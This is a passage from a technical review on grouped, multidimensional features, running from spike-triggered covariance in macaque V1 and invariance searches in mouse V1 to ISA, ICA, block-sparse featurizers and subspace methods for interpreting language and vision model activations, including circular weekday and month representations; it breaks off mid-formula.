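F1/F0 reduces a cell to one number. Spike-triggered covariance instead recovers the filters that influence its firing, without assuming how many there are. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied it to 18 simple and 41 complex cells. They showed each cell a row of bars at its preferred orientation and randomly set each bar to black or white every 10 milliseconds. For each spike, they kept the preceding 160 milliseconds of the stimulus as a list of up to 512 numbers.

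The average of these lists, the spike-triggered average, gives the filter of an ideal simple cell. For an ideal complex cell the average is flat, because a pattern and its negative drive the cell equally well and cancel out. The covariance can still reveal the complex cell's filters. Suppose a filter's output to the random bars is −2, 0 or 2 equally often, and a cell fires only when the output is −2 or 2. The average output before a spike is 0, the same as for all stimuli, but the average squared output is 4, compared with 2.67 for all stimuli. If the cell instead fires only when the output is 0, the average squared output before a spike drops to 0, which reveals a filter that suppresses the cell.

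To search every direction at once, Rust and colleagues removed from each stimulus Sₙ the component along the spike-triggered average, and then computed

C = Σₙ SₙSₙᵀ / (N − 1),

where N is the number of spikes. They applied principal component analysis to C. Directions with significantly more variance than chance would produce are excitatory filters, and directions with significantly less are suppressive ones.

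The energy model predicts a flat average and exactly two excitatory filters for a complex cell. One typical complex cell had a weak average, seven excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. Many complex cells had more than two excitatory filters. Every simple cell had one to three besides its average, although the standard account allows none. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters. In cells that prefer one direction of motion, these filters mostly responded to the opposite direction. The strongest suppression cut the response to the best stimuli by 63 per cent on average.

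Rust and colleagues checked the extra filters by playing them back to some of the cells as short films. For one cell's sixth excitatory filter, the energy model predicted a weak response, but the cell responded strongly. Mixing a suppressive filter into an excitatory film reduced the response, as the full model predicted.

Squaring and adding survived in a modified form. When Rust and colleagues plotted firing rate against the outputs of two filters, the lines of equal firing were ellipses. They could therefore summarise the excitation as

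E = √(w₁s₁² + w₂s₂² + …),

with only positive outputs counted for the spike-triggered average. Unlike the group norm in ISA, E gives the filters unequal weights. A second signal of the same form pools the suppressive filters and mainly divides the response to the excitation.

The number of filters found in a cell is a lower limit, because weak filters become detectable only with enough spikes. Rust and colleagues collected about 55,000 spikes per cell. Touryan and colleagues had earlier studied complex cells in cats and found two excitatory filters in most cells and no suppressive ones. That result fits the energy model, but Rust and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the earlier study recorded fewer spikes.

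The filters also do not correspond one to one to the cell's inputs. Only the subspace they span is unique, and any other set of filters spanning it can give an equivalent model. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell that pools five cosine-and-sine pairs at staggered positions. The analysis returned filters that looked like those of real cells but not like the ten inputs they had built in. So a complex cell may consist of several ordinary energy detectors side by side, in which case it would depart from the energy model less than the number of filters suggests.

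These results agree with Fournier's on whether there are two classes of cell. The extra filters in simple cells behave like parts of a complex cell, responding equally to a pattern and its negative. Rust and colleagues suggest that a cell's sensitivity to phase depends on the weight of these filters relative to the spike-triggered average, and this relative weight can vary by degrees.

### Searching for images that leave the response unchanged

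Experiments with bars and gratings can reveal only the kinds of invariance present in those images. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for invariances without choosing the kind in advance. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while imaging the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any image. Its predictions for new photographs had a median correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, after a correction for noise.

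Using this model in place of the cortex, they could test far more images than they could show a mouse. For each neuron, they first searched for the image that excited it most. They then generated 20 more images, making their pixels as different from one another as possible while keeping each image's predicted response to at least 85 per cent of the best image's. The differences among the 20 show what can change while the neuron still responds strongly. For a simulated simple cell, all 20 looked alike, and for a simulated complex cell, they were the same striped patch at different phases.

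The next day the researchers showed the images to the same neurons. The varied images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the predicted 85. Images made by changing the best one in random directions produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, even though they differed less from the best image in their pixel values. The search had therefore found particular changes that the neurons tolerate. Repeating it from other starting points and with a different kind of network gave similar images.

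Ding and colleagues scored how much each neuron's 20 images differed, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The scores of more than 10,000 neurons formed a continuous spectrum between these ends. Only a small subset of neurons had images that varied in phase like those of a classical complex cell.

Many of the other neurons behaved in a way that neither model includes. They needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to any piece of a certain texture in the rest. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite* invariance and tested it with artificial images. When they filled the whole field with random pieces of a texture, the neurons responded 31 per cent as strongly as they did to the original varied images. When they kept one part fixed and filled only the rest with texture, the neurons responded 86 per cent as strongly. In about three quarters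 of neurons, the texture part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did, so such cells may help to detect the boundary between an object and its background.

The same study offers some support for Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme, in which less tolerant cells feed more tolerant ones. Using a map of the synapses in one mouse's cortex, Ding and colleagues found that the receiving neuron's score was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's. The difference was 0.14 for pairs of neurons whose branches ran close together without connecting. The gap between the two figures is small and is based on only 19 sending neurons.

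These results come from mice, and the search covers only images that strongly excite a neuron. Of 41 million pieces of photographs, only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent level. The search also can't show what suppresses a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, which also used fitted networks, reports that many neurons in macaques and mice fire more for one set of features and less for another. That fits the suppressive filters that Rust and colleagues found.

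The score used by Ding and colleagues can hide differences between neurons. A neuron with a fixed half and a tolerant half can get the same middling score as one that tolerates modest changes everywhere, so the histogram can be smooth even when the difference is plain in the images. F1/F0 has the opposite fault and can divide a smooth population in two. The number of peaks in a histogram therefore means little until someone has worked out how many an even spread would have produced, as with the 100 cells above.

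## How must the method change for artificial networks?

When Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied ISA to photographs, they discarded the finest detail, whitened the rest and tested the learned groups with gratings whose phase they controlled. Few of these steps work unchanged on a language model's activations. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 still treat a group of directions as one feature, but each replaces different parts of ISA.

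### Assumptions that fail on activations

ISA learns one filter per dimension of the data, but under superposition a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. GPT-2 Small, an older language model that researchers often use for tests, has 768 dimensions per layer, so ISA could find at most 384 two-dimensional groups in each layer. If a layer represented 2,000 two-dimensional features, ISA would have to miss most of them or blend them together. A method can learn more directions than there are dimensions, but then many combinations of outputs reconstruct the same activation, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

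The same shortage of room means that the groups can't all be perpendicular. In ISA, independent groups become perpendicular once the data are white, but no linear transformation can do this for 2,000 planes in 768 dimensions. Some groups may still be perpendicular, however. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes a small network trained to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and recover them. The features formed two sets of 20, with at most one feature per set active at a time. When each set was active on 75 per cent of inputs, the network stored the two sets in perpendicular subspaces. When each was active on only 25 per cent, the subspaces overlapped a little, since the sets rarely interfered with each other. In a language model, there is always a current word, so a group that stores it is always active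 and may well be perpendicular to others. A group for the months is active on few words, so keeping it separate matters less.

Equal group sizes are also hard to defend. A feature that is either present or absent needs one direction, while a circle needs two. A helix needs three, although a single number can specify a point's position along it. If the preset size is too small, ISA splits a feature across groups, and if it is too large, ISA puts unrelated features in the same group.

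ISA's density treats all positions within a group as equally common, including opposite ones. That suits phase in photographs, but many features of language models are meaningful in only one direction. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) cites earlier work in which ICA components of word embeddings, vectors that represent single words, were almost always interpretable in only one direction. A norm would count a strongly negative output of such a component as strong evidence for the feature. Even a true circle may be filled unevenly, as the twelve months would occupy twelve places on it with gaps between them.

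The last difficulty is testing. A physiologist can show that a unit's response doesn't depend on phase by shifting a grating and changing nothing else. For most features of text, nobody knows in advance which property the group norm should not depend on, and changing one property of a sentence usually changes others. Months and weekdays are exceptions because their order is known. Researchers therefore rely heavily on artificial data, in which they choose the features and their positions.

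### Whitening and plain ICA

Activations can be whitened like image patches, but SAE researchers usually skip this step. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on one layer of each of two small language models. They penalised activity in the whitened space but undid the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error. To make the code sparse, they tested both the familiar penalty on the sum of the feature strengths and Top-K, which keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

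With both kinds of SAE, whitening made single features better at detecting known properties of the text, raising accuracy from about 76 to 81 per cent. But the SAEs reconstructed about 4 percentage points less of the variance. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones, so the SAE may use some of its capacity on noise. Hyvärinen and Hoyer avoided much of this problem by removing the weakest components before whitening.

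Two other tests measured whether removing a few features affects one concept and leaves others alone. Whitening improved both results for the SAEs with a penalty, but made no significant difference for Top-K. The largest improvement, 372 per cent, raised the penalised SAEs' score from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 that the Top-K SAEs scored without whitening.

Sarawatula and Klindt also simulated two sparse signals mixed in two dimensions. The sparsest solution recovered the true directions only with whitening. But this simulation has as many signals as dimensions, a case ICA already handles, so it can't establish that whitening has the same effect when features outnumber dimensions.

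In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied plain ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They reasoned that an interpretable direction should respond strongly to some words and hardly at all to the rest, so its outputs should be far from Gaussian. They collected a million activations per layer from ordinary text. FastICA, a standard algorithm, reached a stable solution in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. A few activations were far longer than the others and distorted the whitening, and a few components kept changing after the rest had settled.

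Liu and Han made three changes. They divided every activation by its length before whitening, accepted a solution once 95 per cent of its components had settled, and halved the number of components when a layer still failed. With these changes, the method gave usable results in 10 of the 12 layers and took about a fifth fewer steps in total. Dividing by length resembles the contrast correction that Hyvärinen and colleagues applied to photographs. It also makes a score depend on a direction's share of the activation rather than its absolute strength.

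The resulting directions were further from Gaussian than random directions or those of public SAEs, which is expected because ICA searches for such directions. The benchmark results are better evidence. ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts with a few components, and better at selectively removing a concept when Liu and Han changed a small or medium number of components. Many ICA directions matched SAE features, but some had no single SAE feature that captured them well. ICA directions often responded to a set of related words, while SAE features tended to respond at isolated places in the text.

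A method can be useful on activations even when its assumptions are false. Plain ICA gives an auditor a short list of directions to look at before anyone trains an SAE. The list can't be complete, because it has at most one entry per dimension. Each entry is a single direction with a positive and a negative side, and the list doesn't show which directions belong to the same feature.

### A sum of a few shapes

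Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, remove the limit on the number of directions and start from a model of how an activation arises. They assume that a network stores each feature as a low-dimensional shape, such as a line segment, a circle or the surface of a sphere. Mathematicians call smooth shapes of this kind manifolds. Only a few features are active on any input, and each contributes one point on its shape. The activation is the sum of these points,

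x = Σᵢ mᵢ, with i running over the active features,

where mᵢ is a point on shape i. To decompose x, a method has to find out which features are active and where on each shape the point lies. Fel and colleagues argue that only the first part calls for sparseness. An activation should have few features, but there is no reason to prefer points that happen to lie on a coordinate axis.

The method for artificial networks also assumes that each feature's shape fits inside a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. Each feature then has a block D_g of perpendicular, unit-length directions and a short list of coordinates z_g, and it contributes z_g D_g. A block is the same as a group in independent subspace analysis (ISA).

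The penalty follows from assumptions about probability. Suppose that a block is active with probability p and that, when it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ², the most probable code is the one that minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[V(1 − p)/p].

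An inactive block contributes log(1 − p) to the log probability, and an active one contributes log p − log V. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by σ² gives λ, the penalty for switching a block on. With p = 0.01 and R = 3, λ is 6.4σ² for a one-dimensional block, 7.9σ² for a two-dimensional one and 9.3σ² for a three-dimensional one, so a larger block has to reduce the error by more to justify switching it on. The penalty is the same for every position within an active block.

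Fel and colleagues also give a more general reason for letting the penalty depend only on the norm. If we rotate the directions inside a block and rotate the coordinates to match, the block's contribution z_g D_g stays the same. A penalty that changed under this rotation would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The norm is the only property of the coordinates that every rotation preserves, so the penalty can use nothing else. ISA has the same symmetry because of the density Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose.

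This reasoning rules out a fixed preference for certain axes but still allows a learned density that rotates with the axes, such as one with twelve peaks for the months. A penalty on the norm alone is still a simplification for unevenly filled shapes.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of active blocks exactly is infeasible in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). All three rebuild the activation as x̂ = zD and minimise the squared error. They differ in how they compute the code z:

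- Vanilla BSF: z = Π_k(xW + c)
- Grassmannian BSF: z = Π_k(γxDᵀ)
- Group lasso BSF: z = sh_θ(xW + c)

Π_k keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all others to zero. The vanilla BSF learns its encoder W and offset c separately from the decoder D. The Grassmannian BSF uses the same directions to encode and decode, and learns one scale factor γ for all blocks. Directions within each block are perpendicular and have length one. This version comes closest to ISA within a block, but directions in different blocks need not be perpendicular.

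The group lasso BSF replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a learned threshold θ for each block. The operation sh_θ multiplies a block's coordinates by

max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0).

If a group's coordinates are (3, 4), their norm is 5. With a threshold of 2, the factor is 0.6 and the result is (1.8, 2.4), which has norm 3 and the same direction as before. A group with coordinates (1, 1) has a norm of 1.41, which is below the threshold, so both coordinates become zero. In training, this variant adds the sum of the group norms to the squared reconstruction error. ISA minimises the same sum, but here the reconstruction error stops the norms from shrinking to zero.

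None of the variants keeps the rectifier of a standard SAE, which sets negative outputs to zero. With a rectifier, a block of two directions could represent only points in the wedge between them, which is always less than half of the plane. It could represent a circle's points at 20 and 60 degrees, for example, but not those at 200 and 240. Other blocks would have to represent the rest, which splits the feature again. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reach the whole plane with positive weights, but then a two-dimensional feature needs a block of three. A rectifier suits features that are either present or absent, like the one-sided components of word embeddings, but causes these problems for features whose shape surrounds the origin.

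Fel and colleagues still have to choose the block size b. They compare sizes by estimating how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy, because reconstruction error falls whenever b grows and so can't identify the best size. The estimate counts the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks make the list much shorter. Naming 4 active blocks out of 256 takes about 27 bits, while naming 16 active directions out of 1,024 takes about 116, although both codes have 16 active coordinates. Larger blocks also need more bits for coordinates, so there is a best size, which was between two and four for the Grassmannian BSF on the vision model DINOv3. All blocks have the same maximum size, but a block can use fewer dimensions than that. A second measure, the stable rank, estimates how many it uses.

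### Why single directions multiply

An ordinary SAE can also represent a circle, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) calculated how many directions this takes in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature's points lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE may use only one direction for each point. If the nearest direction is at an angle α from the point, the smallest possible error is sin α. To keep the error below 0.1, every point must have a direction within 5.7 degrees. If weights can be negative, each direction also covers the opposite side of the circle, so 16 directions are enough.

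The number grows quickly with the dimension. The same accuracy takes at least 200 directions for a sphere in three dimensions and at least 2,350 for one in four. Each additional dimension multiplies the total by more than ten. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature of dimension d, radius t and permitted error ε, when the SAE may combine at most k directions for that feature:

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k).

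N is the number of directions the SAE needs, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. If only one direction can be active at a time, the exponent is d − 1, so N grows exponentially with the feature's dimension d. For a four-dimensional feature, the exponent falls from 3 to 1 if two directions can be active together. Once k, the number of directions that can be active together, reaches d, this exponential growth disappears, because d perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point exactly.

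This last case limits what the theorem explains. An SAE commonly has dozens of active directions per input and could easily use two for a circle. The geometry forces it to split a feature only when the number of active directions available for that feature is smaller than the feature's dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi observed this in artificial data. With 64 active directions per input, a Top-K SAE used about 32 directions to represent most of a 16-dimensional feature. When they reduced the active directions to 32, the SAE used 647 for the same feature, and reconstruction got worse. For a four-dimensional feature, it used about 8 directions in both settings.

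Their second argument concerns SAEs that penalise the sum of absolute outputs, and it applies even when the SAE has room for a full set of perpendicular directions. This penalty is higher for a point between two directions than for a point on one of them, as in the example of the grating with amplitude 3. If the SAE adds a direction at 45 degrees, a single output of 3 replaces two outputs of 2.12, which lowers the penalty without changing what the SAE can rebuild. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any further direction inside the subspace lowers the average loss if the points are spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty.

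Their alternative, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA), is nearly the same architecture as the vanilla BSF. An encoder Eₖ computes the coordinates of each group, and only the s groups with the largest norms stay active. What SASA adds is a way of adjusting the groups' dimensions. Its objective is

average ‖h − ĥ‖² + μ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗,

where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and μ the weight of the penalty. The matrix DₖEₖ describes how group k turns an activation into its contribution. The symbol ‖·‖∗ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. Penalising this sum pushes unneeded factors towards zero, so a group with six directions can behave like a two-dimensional one.

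The adjustment only partly works. In artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1. Groups matched to eight-dimensional features kept an effective dimension of 7.9. An auditor therefore shouldn't infer a feature's true dimension directly from the size of its group.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the best solution of their objective puts a feature into one group and recovers its subspace. The theorem assumes a single feature, points spread evenly over a sphere, unlimited data and one active group at a time. It does not cover several features added together, as they are in a real layer.

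They further suggest that grouping could save data, since a split feature needs examples for each of its directions. Their bounds don't establish this for small features. For a circle in a 768-dimensional layer, at 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, their formula guarantees a good estimate of the plane from about 529,000 examples. Getting at least one example for each of the 16 single directions requires a minimum of 86. The first number may be far too cautious and the second far too low, so comparing them doesn't show which method needs more data. The bounds favour grouping only when the feature has many dimensions or the permitted error is very small.

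### Groups from nearest neighbours

Huang and Hahn start from features that exclude one another, and use no reconstruction error or penalty on activity. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They expect a network to store such alternatives in one subspace, where they can overlap safely, and to store properties that vary independently in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace then resembles a variable in a computer program, which holds one value at a time.

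To find the subspaces, they learn a rotation R of the whole activation space, which may include a reflection. They compute ĥ = Rh and cut the resulting list of numbers into S pieces. In each piece, they look for the activation's nearest neighbour among many others, and they adjust R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ∗⁽ˢ⁾),

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is piece s of activation n and n∗ is its nearest neighbour in that piece. An activation can have a different neighbour in every piece.

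Nearest-neighbour distances shrink under the right division because a variable's possible values fill little of its subspace. Suppose one variable has three possible values, stored as three arrows in a plane, and a second has two values along a line perpendicular to the plane. If one piece contains the whole plane, its points all lie along the three arrows. If a piece combines one axis of the plane with the perpendicular line, values of the two variables mix and the points spread over an area. A hundred points scattered along a line of length 1 are on average about 0.005 from their nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 when they are scattered over a square with sides of length 1.

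Huang and Hahn connect this with information theory. Short distances to neighbours indicate low entropy, and rotating the whole space leaves its total entropy unchanged. Reducing the separate entropies of the subspaces therefore reduces the multi-information, which Eichhorn and colleagues measured in image codes. The link is only approximate, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance and the objective does not. Still, it means that the method, like ISA, looks for subspaces that are as independent as possible. Unlike ISA, the method doesn't assume that the points in a subspace are distributed evenly in all directions.

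It still keeps two of ISA's restrictions. The pieces together have exactly as many dimensions as the layer, so many features can overlap inside a piece but the pieces can't overlap with one another. The pieces are also perpendicular in the original space rather than in a whitened one. If a network stored two independent variables in directions that weren't perpendicular, whitening could make them perpendicular and let ISA separate them, which a rotation alone can't do.

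A merging procedure determines the group sizes. All groups start small and equal, with 32 dimensions in the experiments on language models. After some training, Huang and Hahn estimate the mutual information between every pair of groups, which measures how much knowing one group reduces uncertainty about the other, and divide it by the pair's total dimension. They merge pairs above a threshold, continue training and repeat until no pair exceeds it. Because groups never split, a two-dimensional circle can't become a group of its own.

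In small artificial networks, the threshold was easy to set. In one example, pairs of pieces that belonged together scored about 0.5 and all other pairs scored below 0.03. The procedure found the right number of groups in two of four cases and came close in the two larger ones, where the rotation had got stuck in solutions that mixed features from different groups. The scores in GPT-2 Small had no such clear gap. With the other settings at their best values, a threshold of 0.02 gave 9 groups in each of four layers, while 0.05 gave between 12 and 15. Huang and Hahn chose 0.04 because it scored best on tests built from mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in the model, so the number of groups depends partly on what was already known about the network.

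The three methods depart from ISA in different places.

| | ISA | BSFs | SASA | Neighbour distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total dimensions of all groups | Same as the reduced data | Can exceed the layer's | Can exceed the layer's | Same as the layer's |
| Whitening | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perpendicular groups | Yes, after whitening | Not required | Not required | Yes, in the original space |
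| Group size | Equal and preset | Equal maximum, partly unused | Equal maximum, reduced by a penalty | Starts equal, grows by merging |
| What training reduces | Sum of group norms | Reconstruction error with few active groups | The same error plus the groups' effective dimensions | Distance to the nearest neighbour |

A "group" can therefore mean different things. A three-dimensional BSF block might hold one kind of visual pattern, active on a few inputs. A 64-dimensional piece from Huang and Hahn's method might hold the identity of the previous word, which has a value on almost every input. Agreement or disagreement between the methods is hard to interpret unless they target structure of the same size.

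### A test with known shapes

Nobody knows the true features of a real layer, so Fel and colleagues first tested their method on artificial activations. They created 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius bands, rolled-up sheets and helices. Giving every feature its own dimensions would have required almost 240, so the features had to overlap. They centred each shape on the origin, scaled all shapes to the same average size and placed them in random subspaces. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, without noise. They generated 300,000 activations for training and 100,000 for testing.

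The evaluation matched each true feature to the learned block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. It then measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block alone could rebuild.

| Method | Variance recovered per feature |
| --- | --- |
| Best possible, with the active subspaces known | 0.99 |
| Three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 |
| Top-K SAE | About 0.53 |
| SMixAE, as published | About 0.71 |
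| SMixAE, with a signed code and block selection | About 0.85 |
| MFA, as published | About 0.38 |
| MFA, with its subspaces added together | About 0.88 |

SMixAE and MFA are two other recent methods that use groups of directions. SMixAE contains a rectifier that shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Recovery improved when Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier, but they changed the rule for selecting groups at the same time, so the rectifier may not explain the whole improvement. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post for the company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that removing the rectifier mattered in all the versions they built.

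The SAE's score of 0.53 measures how badly it fragments a feature, and doesn't mean that it lost nearly half of the information. In this test the SAE had no rectifier, and Fel and colleagues gave it only as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature had dimensions, which is two for a circle. If an SAE has split the circle among ten directions, two of them can't rebuild it, even if all ten could. Someone who knew which directions belonged together could recover more of the feature.

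The test was harder for MFA than for the other methods because MFA assumes that each activation comes from only one region of the space. Here every activation was a sum of four contributions, which fit the BSFs' central assumption but not MFA's. Recovery rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned and added their contributions together. The subspaces were evidently useful, and most of the loss came from how MFA combined them.

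If the BSFs had failed on data that match their model, there would have been little point in trying them on a real network. Their success shows that ordinary training can find overlapping shapes from their sums alone, and that one pass through an encoder is enough to separate them, even though the exact problem is infeasible in general. But the test can't show that a network's activations are sums of such shapes. Topographic ICA passed the same kind of test, yet on photographs it left correlations that its model rules out.

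The artificial data were also easier to analyse than real activations. All shapes were equally common, equally large and independent of one another, whereas features in real text, such as "December" and "Christmas", tend to occur together. Every shape was centred, which favoured codes with both positive and negative values, but some language-model features are meaningful in only one direction. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. The vanilla BSF did best with four active blocks, the true number of active features, and four dimensions per block, enough for the shape with the most dimensions. Researchers could not check these settings in the same way on a real network, because the right answer is unknown.

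Measuring how fast recovery declines when features are correlated, nested or unequal in size would be more useful than getting another good score on ideal data. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that BSFs would be a poor match for language and video if applied directly, because features there can depend on order in time or form hierarchies.

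## What grouped features have been found in artificial networks?

A BSF with three directions per group returns groups of three whether or not the network has any three-dimensional features. A learned group is therefore weak evidence of a multidimensional feature until someone checks that it holds one feature and not several unrelated ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test for this and found circular representations of weekdays and months in language models.

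### When is a group one feature?

Take all the positions that a feature occupies on the inputs where it is active. Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if some rotation and shift of these positions lets us divide the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are independent,

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b),

or the distribution is a mixture of two pieces that don't overlap,

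p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b),

where δ(b) fixes b at zero, so that only a varies on a share w of the inputs. The latitude and longitude of a place could be independent parts. A set of dog breeds with one direction for each breed would be a mixture. If no rotation and shift satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible.

Hyvärinen and Oja illustrated the difference between correlation and dependence with a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Along these axes, the two numbers share one bit of information, so the pair appears to be a two-dimensional feature. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the points lie at (±0.71, ±0.71), all four combinations are equally common, and knowing one number gives no information about the other. The pair is therefore two independent one-dimensional features.

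Points spread evenly around a unit circle can't be split into two independent coordinates. However the axes are rotated, the coordinates a and b satisfy b = ±√(1 − a²), so knowing a determines b except for its sign. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points. The outputs of an ISA group are irreducible for a similar reason. Their density is also rotationally symmetric but not Gaussian, and only a Gaussian has both rotational symmetry and independent coordinates.

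Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between a and b at any rotation. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. The weekdays in GPT-2 had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. A perfect heptagon with equally common days would have an M of only 0.29, since a line can pass through two of its seven corners. The definition, read strictly, would count even this heptagon as a mixture for that reason, so weekdays are irreducible only by degree.

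### Circles of weekdays and months

To find candidate grouped features, Engels and colleagues started with SAEs that assign one direction to each feature. They clustered similar directions, rebuilt each activation from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one cluster showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle grew as intensity increased, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

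Engels and colleagues had picked out the three GPT-2 clusters by eye. The three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by the product of S and 1 − M, so the scores match their visual selection fairly well. But they found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search had missed them.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

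For the intervention, they reduced the activation at the day or month token to five principal components and trained a linear map from these to points on a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. When they varied both the point's radius and its angle in Mistral, the predicted day followed the angle.

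The plane from the SAE cluster worked too, although the clustering had used no information about the task. On layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the difference in score between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the specially trained circle (more negative means a stronger effect). Two layers earlier, the layer-8 SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the circle trained on layer 8 had no effect. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" also lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. The seven weekday points are therefore part of something more continuous, which makes the weekdays a better example of irreducibility than the seven points alone.

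These interventions show that the models get the day or month from the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, however, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition rather than moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. At the last token of the prompt, it combines the month and the number around layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears there only in layers 22 to 25.

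Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from one prompt into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Copying from the month question into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The addition relied on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that part of the layer, and the model used the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These neurons represent numbers with cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. So a circle of months can be irreducible and affect the answer even though the model does the calculation with a different set of circles.

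### One group for curves of every orientation

InceptionV1, an older image-classification network, has a well-known family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in a limited range of orientations. Earlier work with an SAE had found more detectors that filled most of the gaps between these ranges. Using a Grassmannian BSF, Fel and colleagues found a single group that stays active for curves of every orientation. They had allowed the group 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and examined how it used them.

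As a synthetic curve turns through the angle θ, the group's contribution to the activation traces a closed path. Any such path is a sum of Fourier modes,

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (u_ω cos ωθ + v_ω sin ωθ), with ω = 1, 2, 3, …,

where m₀ is the average contribution and u_ω and v_ω are fixed vectors. Mode 1 goes round once per full turn of the curve and accounts for 59 per cent of the variance. Mode 2 goes round twice and accounts for 18 per cent, and mode 3, which goes round three times, accounts for 12 per cent. Curves at 30 and 210 degrees are therefore opposite each other in mode 1 but at the same point in mode 2. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn.

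Fourier modes can describe any path, so some of the variance in modes 2 and 3 could have come from noise or from the method. To rule this out, Fel and colleagues kept only mode 1 of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same trained group. Modes 2 and 3 then each held 0.04 per cent of the variance, hundreds of times less than with the real response. Before the real response reached the group, these modes held even more of its variance, 26 and 17 per cent, so the BSF didn't create this variance.

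This baseline rules out random noise, but almost any smooth response would pass it, because noise spreads over hundreds of modes while a smooth response has most of its variance in the first few. Narrow tuning also requires higher modes. A unit that uses only mode 1 responds as cos θ and stays above half its peak up to 60 degrees either side. Adding modes 2 and 3 with equal weight reduces this to about 28 degrees. So the higher modes may result from the curve neurons' narrow tuning, and they needn't represent separate properties of curves.

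Fel and colleagues compare the group with the energy model of complex cells. If each mode traces a circle of radius A_ω in its own perpendicular plane, the squared group norm is

r² = A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …,

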